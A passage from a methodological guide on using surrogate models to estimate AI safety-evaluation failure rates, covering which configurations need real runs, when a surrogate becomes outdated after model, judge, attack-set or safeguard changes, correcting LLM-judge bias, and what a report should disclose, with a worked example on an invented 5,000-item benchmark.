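Leaving out the uncertain cases would be a serious mistake because it would understate the failure rate, which in the example is 4% among the accepted items and 30% among the rest. Dorner and colleagues raise a similar concern about AI judges that abstain when unsure. If a judge abstains more often when the tested model does badly, averaging over only the answers it does judge will make the model look better than it is.

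### What to send to the pipeline

After fitting and testing the surrogate, the evaluator should run real evaluations on:

1. Every configuration that the developer intends to ship, using fresh prompts. Only real results should certify it.
2. Any configuration whose predicted range includes the safety limit, if the developer still wants to consider it.
3. Any case outside the surrogate's training data, such as a new safeguard or a configuration with far more components on than those tested.
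4. A random sample of the predictions that the evaluator would otherwise accept.

Rare harms and adaptive attacks need the separate evaluations described in the last section.

### When a surrogate is out of date

A surrogate describes one version of the pipeline and the system. The evaluator should record both, and treat any of the following changes as a reason to stop using its predictions until new results are in:

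| Change | What may still be useful | What to run |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The old ranking of configurations, as a guide to what to test first | About ten configurations from across the old ranking, then enough random ones to refit |
| New judge, judge prompt or cutoff | The stored answers | The new judge on the stored answers, with no new model runs |
| New attack set | Predictions for the old attacks | The new attacks on a random sample of configurations |
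| New safeguard | Predictions for configurations with it off | Random configurations with it on |

A change of judge is the cheapest of these to handle if the evaluator has kept the answers. The evaluator shouldn't reuse the old judge's bias correction for the new judge. In tests on fifteen AI judges, *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) found that cheap judges strongly favoured longer answers, while the most capable ones didn't. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that a correction may also fail when the judge stays the same but the tested model changes.

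The evaluator should also repeat a few queries on a schedule to catch unannounced changes to the model. With 24 random configurations and an error of 2.4 points on each, the average error has a standard error of 0.5 points, so a shift of more than about 1 point would be noticeable. A smaller shift, or one that raises some rates and lowers others, could go unnoticed.

### What to disclose

A reader should be able to tell which numbers came from real runs and which came from a surrogate. Song and colleagues recommend reporting the corrected estimate alongside the one from measured results alone, together with the assumptions behind it. For the invented benchmark of 5,000 items, if the surrogate's errors on single items have a standard deviation of 25 points, the report could state:

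- The surrogate alone predicted a failure rate of 7.9%.
- The 200 random items gave 9.0%, with a 95% interval of 5.0% to 13.0%.
- The corrected estimate was 10.9%, with a 95% interval of 7.5% to 14.4%.

If the safety limit is 12%, the evaluator needs more real runs before claiming that the system passes, because both intervals extend above the limit. The surrogate's figure alone would suggest that it passes.

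The report should also explain how the evaluator chose the items or configurations, which data trained the surrogate, and whether the weight λ and the stopping rule were fixed in advance. It should list any runs the evaluator dropped, including answers the judge refused to score. For a surrogate used to choose a configuration, readers also need the number of candidates, the kind of case held out for testing, the noise floor, and the number of false-safe errors among the predictions the evaluator checked. The report should give the versions of the model, judge, attack set and safeguards, and the date of the last real evaluation, so that readers can judge whether the surrogate still describes the system in use.
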